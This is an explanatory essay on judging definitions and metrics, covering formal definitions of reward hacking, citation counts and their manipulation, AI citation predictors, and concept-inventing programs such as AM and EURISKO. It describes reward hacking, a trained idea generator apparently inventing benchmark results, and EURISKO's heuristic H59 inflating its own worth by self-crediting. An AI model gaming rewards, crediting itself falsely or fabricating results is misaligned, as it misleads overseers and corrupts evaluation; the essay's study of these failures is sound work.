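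Benchmarks for the same concept can agree poorly even when none of them is faulty. Desai and colleagues point out that a concept such as safety may have several parts that needn't go together, just as Lyapunov and temporal stability needn't agree about a meadow. Poor agreement becomes a problem when people treat the scores as interchangeable. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) examined 17 influential papers that propose ways to measure social concepts in text and found that only one had fully checked its measure against an independent one.

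### Two definitions of "reward hacking"

AI researchers have also published rival definitions of the same term, and one pair shows how much a score can depend on whether it counts theorems or experiments. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to choose those that earn more of a numerical reward, which is usually a proxy for what the developer wants. In one boat-racing game, a program learned to circle and collect bonus items instead of finishing the race. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is an example of Goodhart's law.

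Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the total reward that policy π earns on average under two reward functions, such as the true reward and the proxy. The pair of reward functions is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

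J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if they rank any two policies in opposite orders. Otherwise, a policy change that raises the proxy reward can't lower the true reward.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room adds 1 to the true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, although the true reward is higher for the two rooms. The proxy and the true reward are therefore a hackable pair. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot definitely cleans or definitely skips each room.

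The proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and never cleans anything else earns 0.5 on the proxy and a true reward of 0.5. One that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy but a true reward of 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If the set of policies includes all the random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state, so policies with equal reward lie along straight contour lines, or their higher-dimensional equivalent. If the contours of two rewards cross, some nearby policies fall between them, and the two rewards rank those policies in opposite orders. The same is true if the set is limited to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies. But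 if the set is finite and its policies differ in what they do, they proved that every reward function has an unhackable partner that isn't constant and ranks the policies differently.

They also wrote software that works out which rankings of policies are possible in a small environment. With two states and two actions, there are four deterministic policies and 24 ways to rank them, and 12 of those rankings can be produced by a reward function. They trained no programs, and they describe their definition as "arguably too strict". It counts a disagreement even when training would never find the policy with the high true reward.

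Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a definition that starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy must have a positive correlation with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

J(π, R) < J(π_base, R).

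A proxy is hackable if a policy that maximizes it does badly on the goal it stands for. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times, because journeys are shorter at higher speeds when people drive normally. But a program that maximized average speed made its cars block the motorway entrances, so the cars already on the motorway sped up while those on the ramps waited indefinitely.

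From the correlation they proved a guarantee. Let r be the correlation, and let G be the gain in proxy reward over the base policy, in standard deviations. Let χ² measure how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions departs from the base policy's. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (G − √((1 − r²) × χ²)),

also in standard deviations. If r is 0.8, G is 2 and χ² is 9, the true reward rises by at least 0.25. If χ² is 16, the bound falls to −0.5 and no longer guarantees an improvement. The formula suggests maximizing the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the base policy.

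Laidlaw and colleagues tried this in five settings. Chatbot developers already apply a penalty to the choice of action at each step. Under this penalty, a program in a simulation of diabetes treatment could give slightly less insulin at each step until the patient's glucose was far outside the healthy range, because each reduction hardly changes its choices. A penalty on the situations that the program reaches prevents this. The table gives the median true reward for the best version of each penalty (higher is better).

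| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | Penalty on choices | Penalty on situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot training | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as on choices |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Optimizing the proxy alone gave a worse result than the base policy every time, and the penalty on situations gave a better one. These results support the method but are a weaker test of the definition, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose settings that earlier researchers had already used to study such failures. The experiments therefore show that the definition covers known cases, but don't show that it excludes the right ones. For the chatbot, the "true" reward was a larger model's score, which they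 found a program could also hack.

A score based on experiments would put Laidlaw and colleagues' definition far ahead, since Skalse and colleagues ran no training experiments. A score based on theorems would be much closer and could favour Skalse and colleagues, whose main results settle when an unhackable proxy can exist at all. The raw number of theorems is a poor guide here too. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses Laidlaw and colleagues' definition in a corollary that its reward functions aren't hackable. But an earlier theorem in the same paper already rules out a policy worse than the starting one, so the corollary mainly restates that theorem in the new vocabulary. (Citation counts are yet another way to compare the two definitions.)

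None of these scores measures incremental validity. All five settings are hackable under both definitions, because in each one the optimized policy did better than the base policy on the proxy and worse on the true reward. To tell the definitions apart, we need a case where they disagree, such as the cleaning robot. Suppose the base policy tosses a coin in each room to decide whether to clean it, which earns an average true reward of 1.5. A robot that maximizes the attic-and-bedroom proxy always cleans both rooms, so it earns at least 2. The proxy is not hackable under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, but it is under Skalse and colleagues' definition if the robot can act at random. A developer deciding whether to replace the coin-tossing robot will find the first answer more useful. But that answer depends on the base policy, and someone who wants a proxy to pass can choose a bad base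 policy.

Predicting failures would be a harder test. Skalse and colleagues mention an earlier study in which optimizing a proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. All nine would probably count as hackable under their definition, so it couldn't be used to identify the five. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition could, but only after someone had found the policy that maximizes the proxy and measured its true reward, by which time the failure has already happened. Checking for a positive correlation between proxy and true reward wouldn't be enough either, since all five of Laidlaw and colleagues' proxies had one. Their bound is the best candidate for predicting failures, because a developer who has estimated the correlation r under the base policy can check the bound during training without measuring the true reward again.

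## Adoption and citations

The quickest way to compare two definitions is to look up how many papers cite the work that introduced each one. Unlike a usage count in Mathlib, a citation count includes work by people who have never written a formal proof. But a citation goes to a whole paper, which may also contain a theorem or a dataset, and a reference list doesn't show what the citing author did with the definition.

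### Used, mentioned or attacked

A citation to the source of a definition is direct evidence of fruitfulness only if the citing author used the definition, by proving something about it or measuring something with it. The author may instead be mentioning it in a list of related work or attacking it as defective.

Researchers have classified citations in similar ways for decades. *Scaling In, Not Up?* (2026) quotes a 1975 scheme by Chubin and Moitra that ranges from "essential" citations, where the findings depend on the cited work, through "perfunctory" ones, made without comment, to "negational" ones. In *Reading Between the Citations*, Ding, Rodríguez Méndez and Omran (2026) distinguish adoption, critique, benchmark and neutral mention. They allow more than one label, since a paper can adopt an earlier method and also try to outperform it.

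In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied a simpler scheme to 1,746 papers from three language-processing conferences held in 2025. A language model labelled 21% of the citations as supporting, 19% as contrasting and 60% as mere mentions. Its labels agreed only moderately with those of human annotators (0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The categories also don't match use and attack exactly, since "supporting" includes findings that merely agree with the author's, and "contrasting" includes any rival method that a paper tries to improve on. Still, even if every supporting citation recorded real use, only about a fifth of all citations would do so.

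Negative citations are much rarer. Catalini, Lacetera and Oettl (2015), in *The incidence and role of negative citations in science*, classified more than 760,000 citations from the *Journal of Immunology*. Only 2.4% were negative, and only 7.1% of the cited papers received a negative citation, according to Physics Today's *Negative citations of scientific papers are rare* (2015). The criticism tended to be of higher-quality papers, and of their findings rather than their theories or methods. Lamers, Boyack and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature*, searched about four million articles for phrases that signal disagreement and found the least disagreement in mathematics and computer science. If definitions, like theories and methods, attract less criticism than findings, people who dislike a definition will usually ignore it, so a lack of criticism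 is weak evidence that a definition is good.

These averages can badly misdescribe a single paper. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* reports that 838 of the 1,153 works citing Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent article linking vaccination to autism did so negatively. Citation counts can also make a critique look more widely accepted than it is. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* (Letrud and Hernes, 2019) examined 613 articles that cited one of three publications exposing a scientific myth, and found that 468 affirmed the myth and only 40 rejected it.

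### Too familiar to cite

Authors stop citing the source of a definition once everyone knows it. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". Hardly anyone who writes about groups or standard deviations cites the person who first defined them. *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (2025) points out that researchers rarely cite Ronald Fisher's 1925 work, which laid the foundations for many of today's statistical methods. *Scale-free identity* (2024) reports only 611 citations for Albert Einstein's paper on the field equations of gravitation.

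Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023) measured hidden citations in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*. They used a statistical model to find phrases that point almost exclusively to one topic and its founding papers. One was "quantum discord", a term from quantum physics that experts associate with a single paper from 2001. They counted a hidden citation whenever a later paper used such a phrase without citing any of the founding papers.

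Meng and colleagues found 343 topics in physics with hidden citations. On average, founding papers had about as many hidden citations as explicit ones, but the ratio varied widely. The 1981 paper that introduced cosmological inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast, had 8.8 hidden citations for every explicit one. Counting both kinds moved it from eighth place to first. They call the figures for single papers provisional, because their method finds hidden citations for a topic and then divides them among its founding papers.

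The error is largest for the most discussed concepts. The more often papers mentioned a topic, the less likely they were to cite its founding papers (a rank correlation of −0.61). Ranking definitions by citations therefore places some of them too low because they have become standard.

A measure like PageRank would recover some of the missing credit by passing it back through intermediate papers. In three of the four topics that Meng and colleagues examined most closely, about 60% of the hidden citations came from papers that cited a review or other work that cited a founding paper. Another remedy is to search for the term itself, but the phrase doesn't appear in the title or abstract of 78.8% of the founding papers. Meng and colleagues infer that other people usually supplied the name later. A search for the author's own term could therefore miss most of the uses, and a search for any term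 also picks up mere mentions.

### Decades of neglect

A definition can also go unused for decades before people need it. In 1844 Hermann Grassmann published a book that developed much of the theory of what we now call vector spaces. It sold so badly that in 1864 the publisher turned about 600 copies into waste paper. In 1888 Giuseppe Peano drew on Grassmann's work to give essentially the modern definition of a vector space, as a collection of things that we can add together and multiply by numbers according to a short list of rules. Few mathematicians took it up until around 1920, when Hermann Weyl, Stefan Banach and others gave similar definitions for their own purposes. The definition is now part of almost every mathematics degree.

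Anyone who measured the adoption of Peano's definition in 1910, 22 years after he published it, would have judged it a failure. The later adopters also worked largely independently of Peano, so he would get little of the credit even in a modern citation count. We can't infer from one famous case how common such delays are. But any deadline for adoption, including the probation period that Gangloff recommends for new definitions in Mathlib, will reject some definitions that people would later have wanted. A longer deadline rejects fewer of them but delays the result.

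### Why people adopt the worse definition

Economists call the benefit of using the same standard as everyone else a network effect, and it can keep an inferior definition in use. Suppose each user's benefit is the definition's own quality plus 0.01 for every person who uses it. An old definition has a quality of 2 and 1,000 users, so each user gets a benefit of 12. A new one has a quality of 5. If everyone switched, each would get 15, but the first person to switch would get only about 5. Nobody gains by switching until about 350 others have switched.

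The direction of electric current is a real example. In the 1740s Benjamin Franklin chose which kind of charge to call positive. Physicists later discovered that the current in a wire consists of moving electrons, which are negative under his convention, so engineers draw current flowing opposite to the electrons. Reversing the signs would spare students some confusion, but it would make existing textbooks and circuit diagrams misleading.

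A prominent author can have a similar effect. After Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz quarrelled over who had invented calculus, British mathematicians kept Newton's dot notation for about a century, partly out of loyalty, while mathematicians on the Continent used Leibniz's dy/dx. A survey of British mathematicians in 1800 would have found overwhelming support for Newton's notation.

Early leads also tend to grow. *Scale-free identity* describes an analysis of physics papers by Golosovsky and Solomon, in which papers that passed roughly 600 citations kept attracting more indefinitely. Liu and colleagues found that people often cite authors close to them in the co-authorship network, especially when the citation is supportive. *Where Do Your Citations Come From?* (Alam, 2026) presents a free tool that separates citations by a researcher's collaborators from citations by outsiders. Counting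 only citations by outsiders would make adoption harder to inflate, but would also exclude collaborators who found the definition useful.

### What users know

The best argument for measuring adoption is that people learn things about a definition by using it that they couldn't learn by reading it. Someone who works with it for a month finds out whether its conditions are easy to check in a new example, which awkward exceptions keep coming up, and whether the next proof needs an extra assumption. Much of this never appears in print. Users can also lose months of work to a bad definition, while someone who only rates it loses nothing. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument about prices in 1945, describing them as a way to pool knowledge scattered among many people. Gangloff's results fit this view, since usage was a better guide to Mathlib's main definitions than any feature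 of their form.

Adoption is better evidence of a definition's fruitfulness when people have a real alternative and choose for themselves. In 1812, Charles Babbage and other Cambridge students founded the Analytical Society to promote Leibniz's notation. They had to relearn their calculus and defy their university's custom, and the notation soon prevailed there. A few dozen people who switch despite such obstacles are better evidence than thousands who use whatever their teachers used. People who try a definition and drop it would be equally informative, but they seldom write a paper about it, so a citation count leaves them out.

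### When citations become a target

Universities and funders use citation counts to judge researchers, which gives researchers a reason to raise them. In *Over-optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics* (2019), Michael Fire and Carlos Guestrin looked for the effects in more than 120 million papers. Over time, reference lists and author lists had grown longer, papers had become shorter, and self-citations had increased. They concluded that citation-based measures were losing their validity. The trends fit Goodhart's law, but they also have explanations other than gaming the metrics. For example, large projects need many authors, and online search makes it easier to find papers to cite.

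In *Citation manipulation through citation mills and pre-print servers* (2025), Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues gave more direct evidence. They posed as a fictional scientist and bought 50 citations from a service that sells them. Citations like these don't involve anybody using an idea, or even reading about it.

AI makes milder forms of optimization easy. *APRES* (2026) describes a system that revises papers using criteria that predict citations. Its developers invoke Goodhart's law and warn that citations may stop reflecting impact as people and AI systems optimize for them. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) reports that rewriting the abstracts of 20 *Nature Communications* papers raised the ratings that AI reviewers gave them.

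Citation counts can become less useful even if nobody games them, if authors let language models choose their references. Liu and colleagues hid the citation sentences in a set of conference papers and asked six models to write replacements and pick papers to cite. The models wrote a smaller share of contrasting citations than people did (11% to 17%, compared with 19%), and the papers they picked were cited 1.3 to 4.5 times as often as those people had picked.

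In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), researchers swapped titles and abstracts between records without moving the surnames or years, and the model's preferences followed the text. Paraphrasing the text made little difference unless it changed the meaning. So the model wasn't simply favouring famous names. But if thousands of authors rely on models with similar preferences, their citations are no longer independent judgments, and the argument from users' knowledge doesn't apply to them.

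### Predicting impact

If a model could predict citations, we could use its prediction as a score before the citations come in. *SCIIMPACT* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 215,928 pairs of papers, datasets, models and code repositories from 19 fields. In each pair, one item had more impact on one of seven measures, and the model being tested had to identify it. For citations, both papers came from the same field and year and had at least 10 citations, and one had at least twice as many as the other.

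They tested 11 language models and then fine-tuned two small ones on the benchmark's training pairs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for OpenAI's o4-mini and for the better of the two small models before and after fine-tuning. Guessing would score 50%.

| Measure of impact | o4-mini | Small model before | Small model after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 68.8 | 63.0 | 69.9 |
| Awards | 77.2 | 68.0 | 83.7 |
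| Patents that refer to the paper | 60.4 | 54.9 | 64.0 |
| News and social media | 62.7 | 58.7 | 72.0 |
| Stars for code on GitHub | 65.8 | 57.3 | 62.6 |
| Dataset downloads | 58.9 | 56.0 | 63.0 |
| Model downloads | 55.7 | 54.1 | 64.4 |

Even after fine-tuning, the model was wrong about three times in ten on pairs where one paper had at least twice the citations of the other. The high score for awards may partly reflect memorization, because language models' training data includes a lot about papers that won a Nobel Prize. The fine-tuned models averaged 89.8% on Nobel papers and 74.8% on other prize-winning papers. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark isn't a pure test of forecasting.

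Li and Jacobson (2026), in *MIRAI*, came closer to a real forecast by training their program only on information available before the test papers appeared. The program used only each paper's title, abstract and date. For papers from early 2021, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.62 with five-year citation counts and 0.47 with PageRank. Li and Jacobson chose not to adjust the counts for field, so the correlations may partly reflect differences in citation rates between fields, which wouldn't help anyone choose between two definitions of the same concept.

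### Training models on citations

Several groups have used citations as a training signal. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 720,341 pairs of preprints, matched by field and date, and rewarded language models for picking the more cited preprint in each pair. Training raised their best model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the more cited preprint in both orders of presentation.

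They also tested the judge outside its training data. It scored 83.1% on papers published after the training period, 88.5% at predicting which of two conference submissions reviewers had rated higher, and 86.3% at predicting online attention. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points when both papers were linked to the same academic, or when their topics closely matched. The judge had therefore learned more than which authors and topics are popular. But all of these tests measure how people received a paper, not whether its ideas helped anyone solve a problem.

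They also used a smaller judge of the same kind to train an idea generator. The generator reads a paper and proposes several follow-up ideas, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Three other language models compared the trained generator's ideas with those of its untrained version, and a majority preferred the trained generator's ideas 81.5% of the time. However, a generator trained with a judge that had learned nothing from citations won 73.0% of the time, so most of the improvement didn't depend on citations.

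Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, extracted a research goal and an idea from each of about 100,000 computer science papers and sorted the papers into five levels by citations per year. Their reward model picked the right level 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5. They then trained a generator on the reward model's predictions and asked three OpenAI models whether each new idea was impactful relative to the published idea for the same goal. By majority vote, the share judged impactful rose from 30.7% to 51.7%. The three evaluators agreed that training helped but disagreed widely about how good the ideas were:

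| Evaluator | Judged impactful before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.5% | 19.9% |

One published example suggests that the training may have taught the generator to invent results. When prompted for a way to detect fake faces, the trained generator produced a description of a named system that nobody had built, including a claim that the system achieves state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets. The untrained version's answer contained no such claim. Kale and colleagues attribute the trained version's better verdict to its more concrete technical detail. A single example can't show how often the generator invents results, but an evaluator could easily mistake invented results for merit.

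Li and Jacobson used their citation predictor to select ideas instead of training a generator on it. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, proposed 32 ideas, and the predictor picked the one with the highest predicted impact. In another version, Haiku picked the idea itself, and in a third there was no selection. Over 300 trials, GPT-5.4 preferred the predictor's picks to the unselected ideas by 48% to 36%, with the rest ties. But it preferred Haiku's picks to the predictor's by 62% to 22%, while the predictor scored its own picks above Haiku's 96% of the time. Li and Jacobson acknowledge that GPT-5.4 and Haiku may simply favor the same kinds of ideas, so we can't tell which selector found better ideas.

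None of these three groups had people carry out the generated ideas, and all three relied on language models to rate them. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covered more than 90,000 proposals from six language models, but it also included blinded expert review. The proposals matched the ideas that research communities were pursuing only 18% as well as human work did. The experts gave their worst ratings to proposals whose ideas no human paper shared, which suggests that the poor match did not come from the models spotting opportunities that people had missed. Compared with papers from 2026, the AI proposals were weakest in expected success and came closest in presentation.

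## Programs that invent concepts and score them

Since the 1970s, researchers have written programs that invent mathematical concepts and score them. These programs spend more time on high-scoring concepts and build new concepts from them, so any flaw in the score affects everything they produce afterward. They are therefore useful experiments on what happens when a proxy for fruitfulness becomes a target.

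### AM and the spread of interest

The best-known early example is AM, which Douglas Lenat wrote as a doctoral student at Stanford. It began with about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, and 115 simple concepts, such as sets and equality, but no concept of number (Lenat 1976, *AM*). AM stored each concept as a form with about 25 blanks for details such as its definition, examples and worth. The program repeatedly chose a blank and tried to fill it in, which sometimes produced a new concept.

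AM's route to numbers began when it looked for examples of equal sets and found very few. One of its heuristics was to loosen any condition that fails ten times as often as it holds. Loosening "these two sets are equal" gave "these two sets are the same size", a forerunner of the natural numbers. AM later reached multiplication and reversed it to get divisors. Another heuristic was to look at the inputs that give a function its most extreme outputs. This led AM to numbers with very few divisors, which are the primes, and to numbers with unusually many, such as 12, which has six, more than any smaller number.

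AM later conjectured that every number has a unique factorization into primes. But Lenat acknowledged that it discovered no mathematics "purely on its own" that was new to humanity.

AM could have as many as 4,000 tasks waiting, so it depended heavily on its ratings. Colton, Bundy and Walsh, in *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*, describe how these worked. Each heuristic that proposed a task also supplied reasons for it, with a number for the strength of each reason. AM combined the numbers into a weighted sum and did the task with the highest total. Its rules for rating a concept included these:

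- A concept is dull if several attempts have turned up few examples of it.
- A concept is interesting if all its examples have some rare property.
- A concept is more interesting if AM has derived it in more than one way.
- A concept is interesting if it is closely related to a very interesting concept.

Like the rule about related concepts, 33 of the 43 heuristics for rating concepts transferred interest from somewhere else. Much of it came from the user, who could interrupt AM to name a concept, which AM treated as a sign of interest. If Lenat named division, AM became much more likely to reach the number of divisors and then the primes. Since AM could invent only about 170 concepts in a session, a few such hints could shape most of what it did.

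### What made AM work

AM's results could have come from its ratings, from Lenat's guidance, or from the materials it started with. Colton and colleagues report that the computer scientists Ritchie and Hanna criticised AM's methods and questioned how accurately Lenat had described the program.

Lenat later gave an explanation that also played down the ratings. AM represented concepts as short LISP programs and made new concepts by altering the code. In *EURISKO*, Lenat argued that this worked because LISP and mathematics are so closely related that small changes to the code for one useful concept often give another. For example, a LISP program can test whether two lists are equal by comparing their first items, then their second items, and so on to the end. Deleting the comparison leaves a program that tests whether the lists are the same length.

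AM also started with the concept of a bag, a collection that can contain the same thing more than once. A bag is a natural way to represent a factorization such as 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. Lenat conceded that AM's discovery of arithmetic had little significance, because the program already had this concept.

Lenat's experiments with AM also suggest that the exact ratings mattered less than the starting concepts. The program still worked after many kinds of "de-tuning", but a few key concepts, such as equality, had a very large effect on its behaviour.

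AM eventually ran out of productive things to do. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, say this happened because it could not find new heuristics for the fields it uncovered. AM had reached number theory but was still exploring it with rules that Lenat had written in advance. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, observed that AM's seeming promise "was not borne out". Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a "methodological failure" because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to understand why it succeeded and failed.

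### The heuristic that credited itself

Lenat designed his next program, EURISKO, to invent heuristics as well as concepts. It gave each a worth between 0 and 1,000, which it revised with experience. In one project, EURISKO designed fleets for a science-fiction war game. It kept two ratings for a weapon called the energy gun, one for its value in battle and one for its value as a subject of study. The battle rating fell from 500 to 100 after simulated battles showed that armour could stop the gun. The study rating fell from 500 to 400 after EURISKO spent some time looking for analogies with other weapons and found little.

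EURISKO based a heuristic's worth partly on what the heuristic had helped to discover, and it recorded who or what had created each item. One of the first heuristics it invented, H59, soon reached a worth of 999 by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a conjecture with high worth. Lenat examined H59 excitedly but couldn't see at first why its worth was so high.

Lenat doesn't give a formula for assigning credit, but the incident shows roughly how the rule worked. A heuristic gained worth when the records named it as a discoverer of something valuable, whether or not it had helped discover it. A scientist could gain credit the same way by adding her name to every good paper her colleagues wrote. This didn't make the conjectures worse, but H59's worth no longer indicated whether it was useful.

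This was hard to prevent because EURISKO's heuristics could change any part of the program, including any safeguard Lenat added. He eventually put a small amount of code where the rest of the program couldn't modify it. A usage count has the same weakness if the system that proposes a definition can also edit the record of its uses.

Another heuristic was to eliminate every heuristic that EURISKO had invented, on the grounds that they were all terrible. Luckily, EURISKO eliminated this heuristic among the first.

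EURISKO's fleets won the game's national tournament in 1981 and 1982. In 1981, most other players entered about 20 large ships with huge guns, while EURISKO entered 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. Some of its designs exploited quirks in the rules. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

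Lenat wanted to win the tournament, so the score measured the right thing. But he pointed out that EURISKO had found loopholes in the game rather than principles of naval design. Anyone using the simulated battles as a proxy for real ones would have been badly misled.

Lenat also reviewed the heuristics after each night's run, removing those he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. He attributed about 60% of the 1981 win to himself and 40% to EURISKO. The program's success is therefore not good evidence that its worth ratings could have guided it without his help.

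EURISKO also worked on elementary mathematics for about 500 hours. It evaluated about a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting. People who inspected the 200 agreed. But it found no powerful new heuristics for set theory or number theory.

### HR's measures as formulas

HR, a program that Simon Colton and his colleagues began in the 1990s, replaced AM's many rules with a few general measures. It stored each concept as a table of examples and made new concepts by manipulating the tables. The user chose a weight for each measure, and HR built on the concepts with the highest weighted sums.

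In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) wrote five of HR's measures as short formulas. The table uses their formulas for all but novelty, which follows Colton and colleagues' description. The last column shows the scores of "prime number" in a hypothetical theory with 200 entities. The theory covers the numbers from 1 to 100, and "prime number" was built in five steps and then used to build ten other entities.

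| Measure of a concept m | Formula | "Prime number" |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 1 / (number of concepts that sort the examples as m does, including m) | 1 |
| Parsimony | 1 / (number of inputs and outputs of m) | 1 |
| Productivity | (entities built using m) / (all entities in the theory) | 0.05 |
| Applicability | (known examples of m) / (known examples and non-examples of m) | 0.25 |
| Comprehensibility | 1 / (number of steps used to build m) | 0.2 |

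"Blip", the arbitrary label for 8, 30 and 77, also gets the maximum score for novelty and parsimony. The concept "is at least 1" scores 1 for applicability, because every number in the theory is an example. HR's original parsimony measure favoured concepts with small tables, which tend to have few examples and therefore score low on applicability.

People can also disagree about whether a high value on a measure should raise or lower a concept's score. Colton and colleagues give the case of even prime numbers. One program might rate the concept as dull because it has only one example, while another might rate it as interesting because it leads to the conjecture that 2 is the only even prime.

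Productivity counts only the program's own uses of a concept. If the program prefers productive concepts, it will use them more often, which raises their productivity further. A concept that gets a few early uses by luck can therefore stay ahead of a better one.

A program can score a concept's comprehensibility as soon as the concept appears, but the concept's productivity is zero until the program uses it. Colton and colleagues write that scores a program calculates once and never updates are necessary but often "fairly blunt".

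HR's developers also gave one of these measures, the number of construction steps, more influence over time. They first used it to choose which finished concepts to show the user, then to choose which concepts to build on, and finally to limit which concepts HR could build. A mistake in the first use only hid a concept from the user, but the final limit kept HR from ever reaching a useful concept that took too many steps.

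HR did contribute to mathematics. It found 14 interesting number sequences that were missing from a standard encyclopedia of sequences, and Colton and colleagues believed all but one were new. It also found theorems about them. One is that if the sum of a number's divisors is prime, then so is the number of its divisors. For example, the five divisors of 16 (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16) add up to 31, and both 5 and 31 are prime.

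### FERMAT and the search for a better score

Lenat and Colton designed their programs' scores by hand. Tsoukalas and colleagues instead tried to find a good score automatically. They built an environment called FERMAT, in which a program starts with a few concepts and can take three kinds of action:

- Make a new definition from existing ones, using one of nine rules.
- Make a conjecture, for instance that two definitions are equivalent.
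- Ask an automated theorem prover to prove or refute a conjecture.

By combining these simple rules, a program can define the primes starting from only zero, equality and the operation of adding 1. Repeating that operation gives addition, and repeating addition gives multiplication. One number divides another if there is a number we can multiply it by to get the other, so a rule for "there is" turns multiplication into divisibility. A counting rule then gives the number of divisors, and requiring exactly 2 gives the primes.

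Most sequences of steps produce nothing interesting, so the program needs a measure of interestingness to guide it. At each step it scores its definitions and picks a few, favouring high scores. It then tries some ways to extend them, scores the results, and keeps one, again favouring high scores.

To judge a measure, Tsoukalas and colleagues listed 180 definitions, theorems and conjectures, mostly from an introductory book on number theory. The program received a reward of 1 each time it produced something on the list and 0 for anything else. A measure's value was the average total reward over many 60-second runs.

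They then searched for better measures using EvoAbstract. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, read some of the best measures so far, each written as a short Python program, and wrote new ones. FERMAT tested the new measures, and the best became examples for the next round. Every eight rounds, the language model also picked out useful pieces of code and saved them for reuse. The researchers compared EvoAbstract with FunSearch, an earlier method that works similarly but doesn't save pieces of code.

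The table shows the average number of listed entities found per run. The "arithmetic" start included addition, multiplication and divisibility. The finite field, a number system with 27 elements, had its own list of 67 entities.

| Measure | Start from zero and adding 1 | Start from arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Novelty | 4.50 | 5.14 | 2.26 |
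| Parsimony | 4.94 | 4.85 | 2.56 |
| Applicability | 4.95 | 5.71 | 2.89 |
| Comprehensibility | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| HR's measures, equally weighted | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| Written by GPT-4o, average of 64 | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
| Written by GPT-4o, best of 64 | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

From the arithmetic start, searches using the evolved measures found about five times as many listed entities as random choice, and nearly three times as many as searches using comprehensibility, the best of HR's measures. Saving pieces of code, as EvoAbstract does, made no clear difference. EvoAbstract led FunSearch by 1.57 from this start, but its results had a standard deviation of 10.50 over four runs, and FunSearch did better from the other two starts.

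Comprehensibility probably did well because an introductory book is full of concepts that take few steps to build. Novelty may have done poorly partly because of an error. The formula printed by Tsoukalas and colleagues gives the share of entities that have the same examples as the concept, so the least novel concepts score highest. If their program used the formula as printed, it rewarded duplicates.

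The evolved measures also had an advantage over the fixed ones, because the search selected them for finding entities on the same list that the researchers then used to compare the measures. A fairer test would hide part of the list during the search and then count only the hidden entities that each measure finds.

### How the measures went wrong

Tsoukalas and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write 64 measures without feedback, and few did better than random choice. One of them had the formula

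score = 0.4 × complexity + 0.3 × influence + 0.2 × specificity + 0.1 × proof bonus,

with a maximum of 1. Each part sounds reasonable, but influence depended on how many other entities the program had built from the concept. Suppose a concept has two parents and the program has built three others from it. By GPT-4o's formula, influence then contributes 0.6 to the score. If the program builds three more, the contribution rises to 1.2, enough for the maximum score whatever the concept is. The proof bonus was 0.1, so proving a theorem added only 0.01.

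A run guided by this measure kept returning to concepts it had already used, including early ones unrelated to the list. The program built more and more convoluted things from them, which scored well for complexity. This is the same kind of feedback as with HR's productivity, and the run moved further from useful mathematics the longer it continued.

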